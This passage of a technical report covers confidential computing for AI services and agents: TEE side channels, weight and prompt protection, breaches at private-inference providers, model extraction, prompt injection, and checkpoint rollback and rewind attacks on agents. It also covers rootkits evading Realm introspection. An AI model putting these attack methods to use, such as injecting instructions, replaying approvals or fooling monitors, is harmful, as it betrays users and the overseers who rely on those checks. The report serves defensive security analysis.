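CCA may also make page tracing harder. In the design Li and colleagues described, the RMM wipes every page the hypervisor takes away, so the hypervisor can't block a page and then restore it with its contents intact. The hypervisor can still see when a Realm first uses new memory. Arm might have to add something like Intel's blocking function to let running Realms move between servers.

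Realms still share caches and scheduling. *Sharing is caring* (2026) notes that they don't need dedicated cores. A tokeniser in a Realm could therefore leak through the cache, as it does on TDX.

None of the attacks described above ran on a CCA chip, in large part because hardware was lacking. Hornetz and colleagues say they couldn't test CCA because no hardware was publicly available. Substitutes such as *OpenCCA* (2025) and Arm's simulator can't show how a real CCA processor leaks. Researchers found many of the flaws in AMD and Intel processors only by experimenting on real machines, so the short list of known attacks on CCA is weak evidence that it is safer.

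### Which defences are worth the cost

Constant-time code adds less overhead to language models than one might expect, because most of the work is matrix multiplication, which normally follows the same steps whatever the prompt says. The tokeniser is an exception, but an oblivious table fixes this with little overhead.

Optimisations that depend on the input are harder to protect. In a mixture-of-experts model, completely hiding which sub-networks, or experts, a token uses would mean running all of them. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, that would take 32 times as much computation in those layers. Running the whole model on a confidential GPU is more practical, because the host can't use page blocking there to see which weights the model reads.

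Padding hides the length of each token in a streamed reply. Adding up to 30 bytes to each of 1,000 tokens would add only 30 KB at most. Hiding the timing inconveniences users more, because the server has to delay tokens and send them at regular intervals. The total length of the reply would still be visible unless the server padded that too.

Dedicated cores keep other customers from sharing a core's private caches, and cost little when a customer already rents a whole eight-GPU server. They protect much less against the host, which can block pages whichever core the virtual machine uses. In one of Hornetz and colleagues' tests, the attacker monitored the victim's memory from separate cores.

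**Limiting the host's powers** would be more effective. Hornetz and colleagues propose letting customers turn off page blocking for virtual machines that never need to move, but TDX has no such setting. For now, software inside the virtual machine can watch for an unusual number of page faults or cache misses, which might catch a careless attacker but doesn't stop the leak.

Application developers can't fix flaws such as Skyfall, StackWarp and Mior, so firmware updates are essential. These updates may take months to reach servers, and installing them can interrupt service. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. An AI company can set its key broker to reject machines with outdated firmware, but until a fix is available, it has to decide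 whether to keep using vulnerable machines.

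## Protecting model weights and users' prompts in hosted services

A hosted AI service usually involves a developer that owns the model, a user who sends prompts, and a host, often a cloud provider, that runs the machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two separate promises that such a service can make with a TEE. One is to hide the developer's weights from the host, and the other is to hide the user's prompts and the replies from everyone but the user and the model.

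A hosted service can protect its model weights without protecting users' prompts. For example, an AI company can use a TEE to hide its weights from the host, but if it decrypts users' TLS connections outside the TEE, it can still read every prompt. A service that runs a public model in a TEE may protect prompts even though it has no secret weights.

| | Hiding weights from the host | Hiding prompts from the provider |
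|---|---|---|
| Distrusted parties | The cloud provider, or a customer who runs the model on its own servers | The developer, the host and the staff of both |
| Code that needs inspection | Everything that can reach the decrypted weights | Everything that handles a prompt or reply unencrypted |
| Who must be able to inspect it | The developer | Users, or reviewers they trust |
| Who holds the keys | The developer's key broker, or the TEE itself | The user's device and the TEE |

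The second promise is harder to keep, mainly because the source code has to be open to outsiders. A developer who wants to protect its weights can review its own software in private, but that review does little to reassure a user who distrusts the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if any one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance, because that party could secretly add functions. They recommend keeping the program in the TEE generic, with no secrets of its own, so that the developer can publish it without revealing anything about the model.

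### What RAND asks of confidential computing

RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report defines five security levels for weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and are meant to stop attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, where it is available, on three conditions:

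- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The developer specifies, audits and signs the TEE's code in advance, and the audit confirms that the code doesn't leak the weights.

Today's Intel and AMD server processors don't meet the condition on physical attacks, so a developer has to rely on the data centre's guards to prevent them.

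The condition on keys rules out the most convenient arrangement, keeping the key in the cloud provider's own key service. The provider could access the key there, and an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could use it to decrypt the weights by changing one access policy. A key broker on the developer's own machine avoids both problems, but the developer has to build it securely and make sure it checks attestation correctly. RAND's condition goes further and effectively requires the key service to run inside the TEE, which is difficult when the TEE has no permanent storage. One workaround is to keep a TEE running continuously and store the key in its memory.

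Wherever the key is kept, the developer has to stop old versions of the software from getting it. Otherwise an attacker can start an old version with a known flaw, let it pass attestation, and exploit the flaw once the software has the key.

Encrypting the weights for hosting also doesn't protect copies made earlier, and training normally leaves an unencrypted copy outside the TEE. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE too. Either way, the developer's own staff would no longer have direct access to the weights.

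### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic outlines its design in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so the company puts a small program, the trusted loader, between the chip and the rest of the serving software. The loader accepts encrypted data, decrypts it, sends it to the chip and returns encrypted results. The loader looks like an AI chip to the other software, so engineers can change that software often without giving it access to decrypted data.

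The loader runs in its own virtual machine and accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. A keyserver checks measurements of how the loader's virtual machine started and releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. The weights stay encrypted in storage and never leave the loader in readable form.

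This design doesn't yet hide the weights from a malicious host. Anthropic writes that sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an AI chip isn't well established, so for now it relies on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. The design mainly protects the weights from people who break into other parts of Anthropic's systems.

Users also have to trust Anthropic. A separate server decrypts each prompt, converts it into tokens and encrypts it again before passing it on, so a prompt is exposed to more software than the weights are. Anthropic decides which code the keyserver approves. The company is exploring versions in which other organisations check the code and run their own keyservers, which would give users better evidence. It describes all of this as early research and hasn't committed to offering it as a product.

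### Services that hide prompts from their operators

Apple and Google already run services designed to keep their own staff from reading users' prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The device encrypts each request so that only a server running a software build listed in Apple's public log can read it. Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for its Gemini models. Each company runs its service on hardware it designed.

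Meta's Private Processing, which can summarise WhatsApp messages for users who opt in, uses standard parts. According to Trail of Bits, it combines AMD virtual machines with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

*OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open system on standard hardware. It argues that other companies can't adopt the Apple and Google services, because these depend on proprietary hardware and closed software, and that flaws in the services' designs can undermine the privacy they promise.

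OpenAI began testing a comparable service, Private Inference, on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers can send data to models running in isolated, attested environments that OpenAI can't see into. The service is in alpha, and OpenAI hasn't announced a price.

| System | What it is meant to hide | Status in early December 2026 |
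|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests, from Apple | In use |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Users' requests, from Google | In use |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp messages, from Meta | In use |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Business customers' data, from OpenAI | Alpha test |
| Anthropic's trusted loader | Weights and prompts, from the rest of the serving system | Research design |

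A provider that can't read prompts also can't check them for misuse. Some misuse is visible only across several requests, such as a cyberattack split into harmless-looking questions. To catch such misuse, Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

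OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and later described it in a white paper. It is meant for customers with "zero data retention", an agreement that the provider won't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. The customer stores past conversations on its own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

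The software still has to read the conversations to judge them, so customers need a reason to believe that it sends OpenAI nothing else. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. The scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

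Anthropic announced a similar scheme in September. In *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that customers will keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and will receive automated alerts that Anthropic's staff have not reviewed.

### Does a provider that can't read the data still need to be trusted?

Supporters of these services often say that users no longer have to trust the provider. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a provider can't read users' queries and that a subpoena can't force it to hand them over. In the *Security Model* for its encrypted service, the AI company Cohere lists itself and the cloud provider among the parties that customers don't have to trust, but acknowledges that some of the low-level firmware is closed-source.

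Events in November 2026 showed why customers would want this. Researchers at the security company Dragos had spent several months sending about two million prompts to AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it had come from. At least three providers had been breached, and The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing prompts for months.

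OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many model providers, responded by removing three of them. It says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model. Some of these removals were precautionary.

Some companies have broken promises not to retain users' data. Kang (2026) reports in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that Fireworks AI kept data from the software company Notion despite a contract forbidding it. The developer MiniMax admitted that its security system had saved links from prompts and later opened them, including links from requests marked as zero-retention.

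A TEE should be able to replace such promises with technical evidence, but only if it is actually in use, the code inside it is sound, and no secret travels outside the encryption. Three cases that came to light in November each failed to meet one of these conditions.

### Phala: a server in bypass mode

Phala sells private inference that runs only in TEEs. Its *Private Inference* page describes encrypted connections from the customer to a gateway and from the gateway to the model, with attestation at both steps and no point in between where anyone could read the text.

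Phala nevertheless appears to be one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed, along with AtlasCloud and GMICloud. OpenRouter hasn't named them, but Miller (2026) tentatively identifies them in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE wasn't protecting the prompts. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases of Phala's customer traffic passing through software left in bypass mode.

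Phala published a preliminary report and then a detailed one. According to Kang, Phala says an attacker could read requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed. That is a fair defence of the hardware, but it doesn't help customers who paid for a service in which the hardware was supposed to protect them. A customer's software could have refused to connect if it had checked the attestation itself and the attestation revealed the bypass mode. Customers who reach a model through a reseller may never make that check.

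Phala lost most of its traffic because of the breach. OpenRouter had been sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, and this stopped after 11 November.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a June incident in which an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management interface, which is outside the TEE, to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes.

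### NEAR AI: a flaw in the measured code

NEAR AI also sells confidential inference, and an attacker broke into its server while the TEE was on. The attacker got in through SGLang, the open-source program that served NEAR AI's models. SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights while it runs, and this function can run code contained in the data it receives. It is supposed to be protected by an administrator's password, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's own proxy program still blocked access to the function from the internet, but between 6 and 8 November the attacker used a bug in the proxy to get a request through and ran malicious code on the server.

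NEAR AI disclosed the attack on 9 November in its *Security Incident Report* (2026). On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents running outside the TEE. Logs exposed two customers' access keys.

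NEAR AI responded, correctly, that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE. It fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials, and promised to examine the serving software as rigorously as the TEE. But its report attributes the attack to the SGLang vulnerability and doesn't mention the missing password or the bug in its proxy, both of which were the company's responsibility.

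Attestation couldn't have revealed the attack, because the server was running the flawed code that NEAR AI had published. Anyone could read the configuration and see that it had no password.

### Venice: a reply key outside the encryption

Venice resells access to models that run in other companies' TEEs, and offers what it calls end-to-end encryption. The user's app encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The app also sends a public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the reply. The request looks like this:

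Request = Enc_TEE(prompt), reply key

The reply key isn't encrypted. It travels in a header, a line of information attached to the request, and Venice's server rewrites that header each time it forwards a request. A dishonest employee, or someone who broke into the server, could insert their own key. The TEE would then encrypt the reply with that key, and the attacker could read it.

A researcher known as KTibow reported the flaw in November. According to KTibow, Venice or Phala could also add an instruction telling the model to repeat everything said so far. Combined with a swapped key, this would expose the user's prompts as well as the replies.

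Someone could exploit this weakness, but its existence isn't evidence that anyone has. Miller's source for the rewriting of the header is Venice's own public documentation, so the company wasn't concealing it. NEAR AI designed the message format, and Phala kept it as an older option.

The remedy is to put the key inside the encrypted message along with the whole conversation:

Request = Enc_TEE(prompt, reply key)

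If the encryption also detects changes, a server in the middle can't replace the key without invalidating the prompt. It could send the TEE a new request, but it would get back only the answer to that request.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a service meets all three conditions, a customer can learn about the model by using it. The TEE does not prevent this, because the service is meant to answer questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore count defences against extracting a model from its deployed service as part of keeping the model confidential.

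One method recovers some of the model's actual numbers. To choose the next token, a language model computes a vector h of length d and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The model's last layer combines the d columns of a matrix W to produce z, which contains a score for every possible token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 4,096, each z has 100,000 numbers but is always a combination of the same 4,096 columns. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 4,096 complete sets of scores can therefore find d by counting how many of the sets are linearly independent. They can also recover W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. This exposes only the last layer, and a service can make it much harder by returning only text or a few of the scores.

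An attacker can distill a model using only text, by sending it many prompts, collecting the replies and training another model to imitate them. The copy has different weights and is usually less capable, but it may do well enough at the tasks the attacker cares about.

Anthropic suggests limiting how much data can leave a server that holds decrypted weights. Such a limit works well against theft of the weights themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, which would take about 116 days to copy at 100 KB per second. But the same limit would hardly slow down distillation, because it allows 25,000 tokens of replies per second if a token is about four bytes of text.

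Providers have to detect distillation in other ways, for example by noticing that a group of accounts is sending unusually systematic prompts. This is harder when the provider can't read the prompts, so protecting the model can conflict with keeping users' prompts private. Automated checks across related conversations, like OpenAI's, can reduce the conflict. Anthropic also mentions having the loader require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests, before running the model.

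### Other attacks that a TEE permits

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them and send private information to the attacker. The TEE protects the computation from outside interference, but it doesn't stop this attack because the instructions arrive as normal input. The danger is greater for agents that hold credentials.

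Insiders can approve malicious code. If an engineer adds a function that copies prompts elsewhere, and the reviewers miss it or cooperate, the build server will sign the new version and the keyserver will accept it. If several reviewers are required, more people have to be dishonest or careless for the change to get through. Publishing the code lets outsiders find the change, though perhaps only after it has been used. An attacker who takes over the build server may be able to add the function without involving the engineers.

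Confidential computing lets users verify which software a service is running, but it doesn't verify who is logging in. A thief with a user's password can log in as that user and read any saved conversations the account can open, even when the attestation is genuine and the encryption works.

### Audits, bounties and proofs

The flaws at NEAR AI and Venice were in public code or documentation. Publishing code helps only if someone competent examines it, and Miller found that this rarely happens systematically. The security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, the toolkit beneath NEAR AI's and Phala's services, in 2025, but professionals hadn't audited the rest of the software behind these services. Miller also knew of no private inference provider that offered a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) for its service.

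Larger companies have invited more outside scrutiny, and the results suggest that it is worthwhile. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's Private Processing, including eight high-severity ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. Apple pays for reports of security flaws in Private Cloud Compute. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher at the security company Sentry describes earning $150,000 for a path traversal flaw, in which a specially written file name directs a program to a folder it shouldn't use.

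Audits can also narrowly miss an attack. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them from outside requests. It didn't notice that one of those functions could run code, or that the proxy had a bug. Four volunteer reviews between March and November, including one by Miller, also failed to find the flaw in Venice's encryption.

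Reviewers also have to check more than the program's identity. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based AI services and found nine kinds of recurring failure. In some cases, a client's checks could succeed when the service was running a different model from the one the customer had approved, or when there was no evidence that the processor and GPU had worked on the same request.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible run of a program, including cases a reviewer wouldn't think of. Kang describes two such proofs for zero-retention inference, which took different approaches.

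Verity is a service built to be verified, and it runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers proved that each successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and is sent over the encrypted connection of the user who asked. This is stronger than proving that the program uses memory correctly, because it also rules out leaks between users through valid memory accesses. For example, if Bob uses the server after Alice asks about her medical records, a program without this guarantee could read entries her request left in the KV cache and let them influence his reply.

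Bastion builds on llama2.c, a small program for running Llama 2 models. Bastion's developers proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of the seven-billion-parameter model. Such a proof would have been valuable at NEAR AI, where the attacker used a weight update to run code.

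Both programs are much simpler than SGLang, which serves many models and users at once across several GPUs. Proving the same properties for software of that size would take far more work, and the developers would have to update the proof as the software changed. A provider could reduce the work by limiting the proof to a small component that handles decrypted data, much like Anthropic's loader, and keeping everything else outside the TEE. The proof protects users only when the server is running the proved program, so users' software still has to check the attestation before it sends a prompt.

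## Storing, moving and monitoring the state of AI agents

An agent may work for hours and needs its accumulated notes and credentials throughout, whereas a hosted model can discard a request once it has sent the reply. Agent software therefore saves checkpoints, so that the operator can resume the agent if the machine fails or the provider needs it for something else.

A checkpoint rarely holds an agent's full state. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkpointing systems and sorted them by what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent software's own records, such as messages and unfinished steps. Hermes and Cline mainly save project files. E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its memory and running programs. None of these can save the state of outside systems, so restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

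### One agent from start to restart

Suppose a company runs an agent in a Realm to answer customers' emails, and the agent holds an access token for the company's mailbox.

| Stage | What happens | What leaves protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The Realm proves its identity through attestation, and the company's key broker sends it a storage key and the mailbox token | Both secrets cross the host's network, encrypted for this Realm |
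| Tool call | The agent connects to the mail server over TLS | The mail provider receives the token and reads the messages; the host sees only their size, timing and destination |
| Snapshot | Software in the Realm encrypts the conversation, notes and token and writes them to the host's disk | An encrypted copy that the host can keep, delete or swap for an older one |
| Migration | A new Realm on another server passes attestation, gets the storage key and loads the snapshot | The same encrypted copy, while the old Realm may still be running with its own token |
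| Restart | After a crash, a new Realm loads a snapshot | The host chooses which snapshot to supply |

Software inside the Realm has to make the snapshot, because the host can't read the memory it would need to save. The company could also leave the token out of the snapshot and have the broker issue a new one at each start. The snapshot would then contain no mailbox token for anyone to steal or restore.

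### Sealed storage and rollback

Sealing means encrypting data so that only software with a particular attested identity can decrypt it. The key can come from a broker, as in the example, or from the chip. Islet derives sealing keys from a secret unique to one chip and from the machine's lifecycle state, so an attacker can't unseal the data on another machine or in debug mode. An agent that moves between servers therefore needs a key from outside the chip.

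As with main memory, encryption and integrity checks don't show whether a snapshot is the latest one. If the host keeps Monday's snapshot and supplies it again on Friday, it will still pass the integrity checks. This rollback attack, unlike memory replay, needs no device on the memory bus, because the host already controls the disk.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which *CRISP* (2024) defines as one that can go up but can't go down or be reset. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-Store* that confidential virtual machines have no such counter in hardware. SGX had one, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counter could wear out within days. CVM-Store, their storage system for AMD's SEV-SNP, instead uses a trusted counter service outside the virtual machine.

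### How a spent budget comes back

Suppose the email agent may spend $500 on refunds. Snapshot 7 records that it has $500 left. The agent pays out $400 and saves snapshot 8, which records that $100 is left. The host then stops the Realm and restores snapshot 7. The agent's saved state again shows $500 left, so it could pay out up to $900 in total.

To prevent this, the software puts a version number v inside each encrypted snapshot, and the counter service holds the latest number, c. A restarted Realm accepts a snapshot only if

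v = c

After snapshot 8, c is 8, so the Realm rejects snapshot 7.

The agent should save the planned payment, wait for the counter to reach 8, and only then pay. If it pays before saving, the host can stop the Realm between the two steps, and snapshot 7 will still be the latest and pass the check even though the money has gone. If the agent saves first and then crashes, its restored state includes the planned payment, so it can check with the bank whether the payment went through.

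CVM-Store groups counter updates into batches, at intervals that the application can set between 1 and 281 milliseconds, and a crash can undo anything since the last completed batch. An agent can reasonably wait a quarter of a second for a batch to complete before issuing a refund, but waiting that long each time it writes a small note would slow it down. Encryption slows access to large files only a little. Sommer and colleagues measured writes within about 1% of the drive's full speed and reads within 1% to 19%. Those figures are a poor guide for small records, which may make up most of an agent's state.

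Migration must carry the counter's value with the data. *TALOS*, the design in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), adds the old value to a new counter that starts at zero. If the old enclave had reached 41, the new one continues from 41. A counter held by an outside service stays in place during a move, and it can also expose a duplicate agent if the service accepts only one request to advance from 8 to 9.

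### When the latest snapshot isn't enough

A counter detects a host that secretly restores old data, but it doesn't help when the agent's own software restores a checkpoint as part of its normal work. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends someone $500 and then contacts a receipt service that the recipient controls. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays the recipient again.

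Banks normally catch such repeats by checking the payment's reference number, which works because an ordinary program retries with the same one. A language model rewrites the request and may generate a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten that didn't.

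Rewinding an agent can also restore permissions it has already used. In another test, an agent obtained a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. A dishonest employee then rewound the agent to the moment after the approval and told it to delete a different customer's data. This worked both times when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. These experiments are small, but the list clearly made the difference, because rewinding the agent left it unchanged.

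The same applies to the mailbox token. If the company revokes it and the mail server checks each token against its own records, restoring an old snapshot won't make the token valid again. But if the agent's notes are the only record that it may no longer forward mail outside the company, restoring notes from before that rule was added removes the rule.

Wu and colleagues show that restoring only part of an agent's state can be just as harmful. Suppose an agent removes malware from a project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the agent's record, the agent may release the malware as safe. The researchers carried out this kind of attack on Hermes, caused unauthorised mail forwarding with Cline, and made LangGraph pay twice. They didn't have to forge a checkpoint or break the recovery software.

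Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. This model would return the old result for a repeated payment and block a changed request until someone approved it as a new course of action. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could make mistakes or be fooled.

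Backups need protection from the agent as well as the host. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), backups in protected storage allowed recovery from all eight attacks tested, but an attack deleted backups that the compromised agent could reach. Each recovery also erased a legitimate update made since the backup.

### What Arm specifies for pausing a machine

Arm's 2021 Security Model distinguishes suspending a machine, which keeps its main memory powered, from hibernating it, which saves its state to storage and switches it off.

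Version 1.0 of Arm's security model doesn't support hibernation, but it sets rules for any later version that does. The machine must protect the saved state against reading, alteration and replay, and only the Monitor may contain the security logic. Arm outlines a process in which the host first writes out the Realms' memory in protected form, then the RMM's, then the Monitor's. The RMM and the Monitor each keep a small record in tamper-resistant storage on the chip, and the machine needs these records to restore everything in reverse order. Arm doesn't define the format of the protected memory.

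When a machine is suspended, Arm requires the same protections only "as far as possible" and expects them to match those the memory has while the machine is running. A machine with baseline memory encryption therefore has no replay protection while suspended. Arm's examples of replay include returning a Realm to an earlier known state.

Both sets of rules apply to whole machines. Arm suggests that the chip's unique key could be a seed for sealing, but it puts secure storage for Realms outside the scope of version 1.0. An agent's owner has to arrange snapshots, keys and counters separately.

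### Sharing memory between Realms

An agent system often has several parts, such as the agent, the model and a program that handles network connections. Running each in its own Realm limits the damage if one is compromised. But standard Realms can exchange data only through memory that the host can also read, so they must encrypt every message.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, modified the RMM so that several Realms can share private memory. This relaxes the RMM's usual rule that each private page belongs to a single Realm. Setting up a shared region takes four steps:

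1. One Realm, the provider, sets aside part of its private memory.
2. The owners of the two Realms check each other's attestation, which now includes a unique identifier for each Realm. Each owner gives its own Realm the other's identifier.
3. The provider tells the RMM which Realm may join and whether it may write or only read. The other Realm separately agrees to join and reserves a region of the same size.
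4. The RMM maps the same physical pages into both Realms. The provider can withdraw access later.

The new identifier is necessary because the RMM otherwise tells Realms apart by a memory address that the hypervisor chooses. A hostile hypervisor could shut down an approved Realm and start a malicious one at the same address.

Abdollahi and colleagues found that sharing memory between Realms took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles per message than sending OpenSSL-encrypted messages through host memory. Sharing was about as fast as sending unencrypted messages through host memory, so the saving came from avoiding encryption. Realms can also use this method to share one copy of a model. Total memory use fell by 44%, from 7,800 to 4,330 MB, when three Realms shared a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 17% when two Realms shared a small GPT-2 model.

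The speed tests ran on an OpenCCA board, so the results on a real chip may differ. The change adds 1,825 lines to the RMM, about 6%, and nobody has yet extended the RMM's formal proofs to cover it. The change was possible because Arm leaves the separation between Realms to firmware. AMD's SEV-SNP couldn't support this kind of sharing without new hardware, because its table allows each private page only one owner.

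### Limiting where an agent can send data

CAEC assumes that Realms which share memory trust each other. This is risky for an agent that writes and runs new code, since attestation at launch can't cover code written later. *Sharing is caring* presents MICA, an extension of CAEC that restricts a Realm's connections without relying on the code inside it.

Each Realm gives the RMM a policy that states which Realms it may share memory with and whether it may communicate with the host. The policy can also restrict what those other Realms communicate with. The RMM checks that all the policies are compatible, enforces them, and refuses later changes to them. A customer can then get one attestation that covers the group of Realms and their policies.

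In the email example, the company could keep the mailbox token in a small gateway Realm and cut the agent's Realm off from the host. The agent could ask the gateway to send a message, but couldn't copy the token or open another connection. The company would still have to trust the gateway's code, and MICA doesn't stop leaks through timing or shared processor hardware.

MICA adds 3,723 lines of code to the RMM, about 7%. Uploading a policy takes about 1.5 seconds, and attesting a group takes 246 milliseconds for two Realms or 598 for three. These are minor delays for an agent that runs for hours.

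### Separating components inside one Realm

Splitting an agent across Realms means running several operating systems. A company might prefer to separate the parts within one Realm, but *CCX* (2026) notes that CCA has no built-in way to isolate processes, or parts of a process, from each other.

Arm's planned version 1.1 adds "planes", which divide a Realm into compartments. Software in plane 0 controls what memory the other planes can reach, so they all have to trust it. The number of planes can't change while the Realm is running. The *Change-log and Release notes* for TF-RMM, Arm's reference firmware, already list support for planes.

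*More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to isolate individual functions within a program. A developer marks a secret, such as a key, and a modified compiler finds every function that handles it. The Monitor keeps more than one Granule Protection Table and uses the one that allows access to the secret only while those functions run. Even the operating system can't read the secret. In tests with cryptographic workloads, programs took 1.01 to 1.43 times as long to run.

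This could stop malware elsewhere in an agent's process from reading the mailbox token, but it wouldn't prevent someone from tricking the agent into calling the function that sends mail. A cloud customer couldn't adopt the method alone, because it requires a modified Monitor.

### What the host can no longer investigate

On an ordinary server, a cloud provider can examine a suspicious virtual machine from outside by having the hypervisor scan the machine's memory for malware. The malware can't easily hide because it doesn't control the hypervisor. This technique, called virtual machine introspection, doesn't work on a Realm.

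If the email agent starts attacking other companies' websites, the provider can see where the traffic is going and can cut the connection or shut down the Realm. But it can't copy the memory first to find out what happened, and the RMM wipes that memory when the provider reclaims it. The Realm's owner may not be able to investigate either, because if an attacker controls the Realm's operating system, the tools running on it may report that everything is normal.

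### How RealmEye inspects a Realm

*RealmEye* puts the inspection code in the RMM, which can already read Realm memory and can't be altered by software inside the Realm. In its main example, an attacker gets into a Realm running a language model through a network flaw or a poisoned software package. The attacker then installs a rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system) to steal the model's weights.

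RealmEye scans a Realm just before the RMM lets it resume, so nothing in the Realm can change during the scan. The RMM encrypts the result for the Realm's owner and passes it to the host for delivery. The owner can request a scan, but the request goes through the host, which could trigger the rootkit to hide. RealmEye therefore also lets the RMM decide when to scan without notifying the host. If the intervals were regular, though, the host might be able to predict the scans by timing how long the Realm takes to resume.

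The researchers tested two checks against Diamorphine, a real rootkit for Linux:

- **Hidden processes.** RealmEye reads the kernel's own list of running programs. It found a program that Diamorphine had hidden from the usual tools.
- **Altered system calls.** Programs request services from the kernel through a table of functions. RealmEye detected that Diamorphine had replaced two entries with its own code.

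Both checks worked without false alarms, but they were tested against only one rootkit. A more careful rootkit could remove its program from the kernel's list. RealmEye finds the function table by starting from a processor register that the paper says software in the Realm can't forge. But an Arm kernel can normally write to that register, so a rootkit that controls the kernel might be able to mislead the search.

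Listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million cycles. Checking the function table took about 192 million, most of them spent finding the table. Each command from the owner also took about 502 microseconds or more. These figures come from Arm's simulator, so they show which operations take a lot of computation but not how long a real Realm would pause.

### What RealmEye adds to the trusted computing base

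RealmEye requires no new component that customers must trust, but it makes the RMM larger and adds to its functions. The encryption code alone is about 100 lines, and the paper doesn't give a total for all the new code. The new code reads data structures that a hostile kernel may have prepared, so a bug in it could put every Realm on the machine at risk.

The RealmEye prototype isn't ready for real use. Its encryption key is written into the code, although the design calls for a key agreed through attestation. Each full scan returns one 16-byte block containing the number of processes and a status code. As the paper describes it, the block contains no random value or counter, so the host could save a "clean" result and deliver it again after an attack. A better key wouldn't prevent this unless each result also had a unique number. RealmEye also lets standard analysis tools send commands to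 read a Realm's memory and registers. A deployed version would have to accept these commands only from the owner and encrypt every answer, because otherwise the host could use them to read the Realm.

### Who should be able to look inside

Providers have good reasons to want a way to investigate, since their machines may be used to attack other people. But if a provider's investigators can read a Realm, so can a dishonest administrator or an intruder who takes over an investigator's account. The customer would again have to trust the host.

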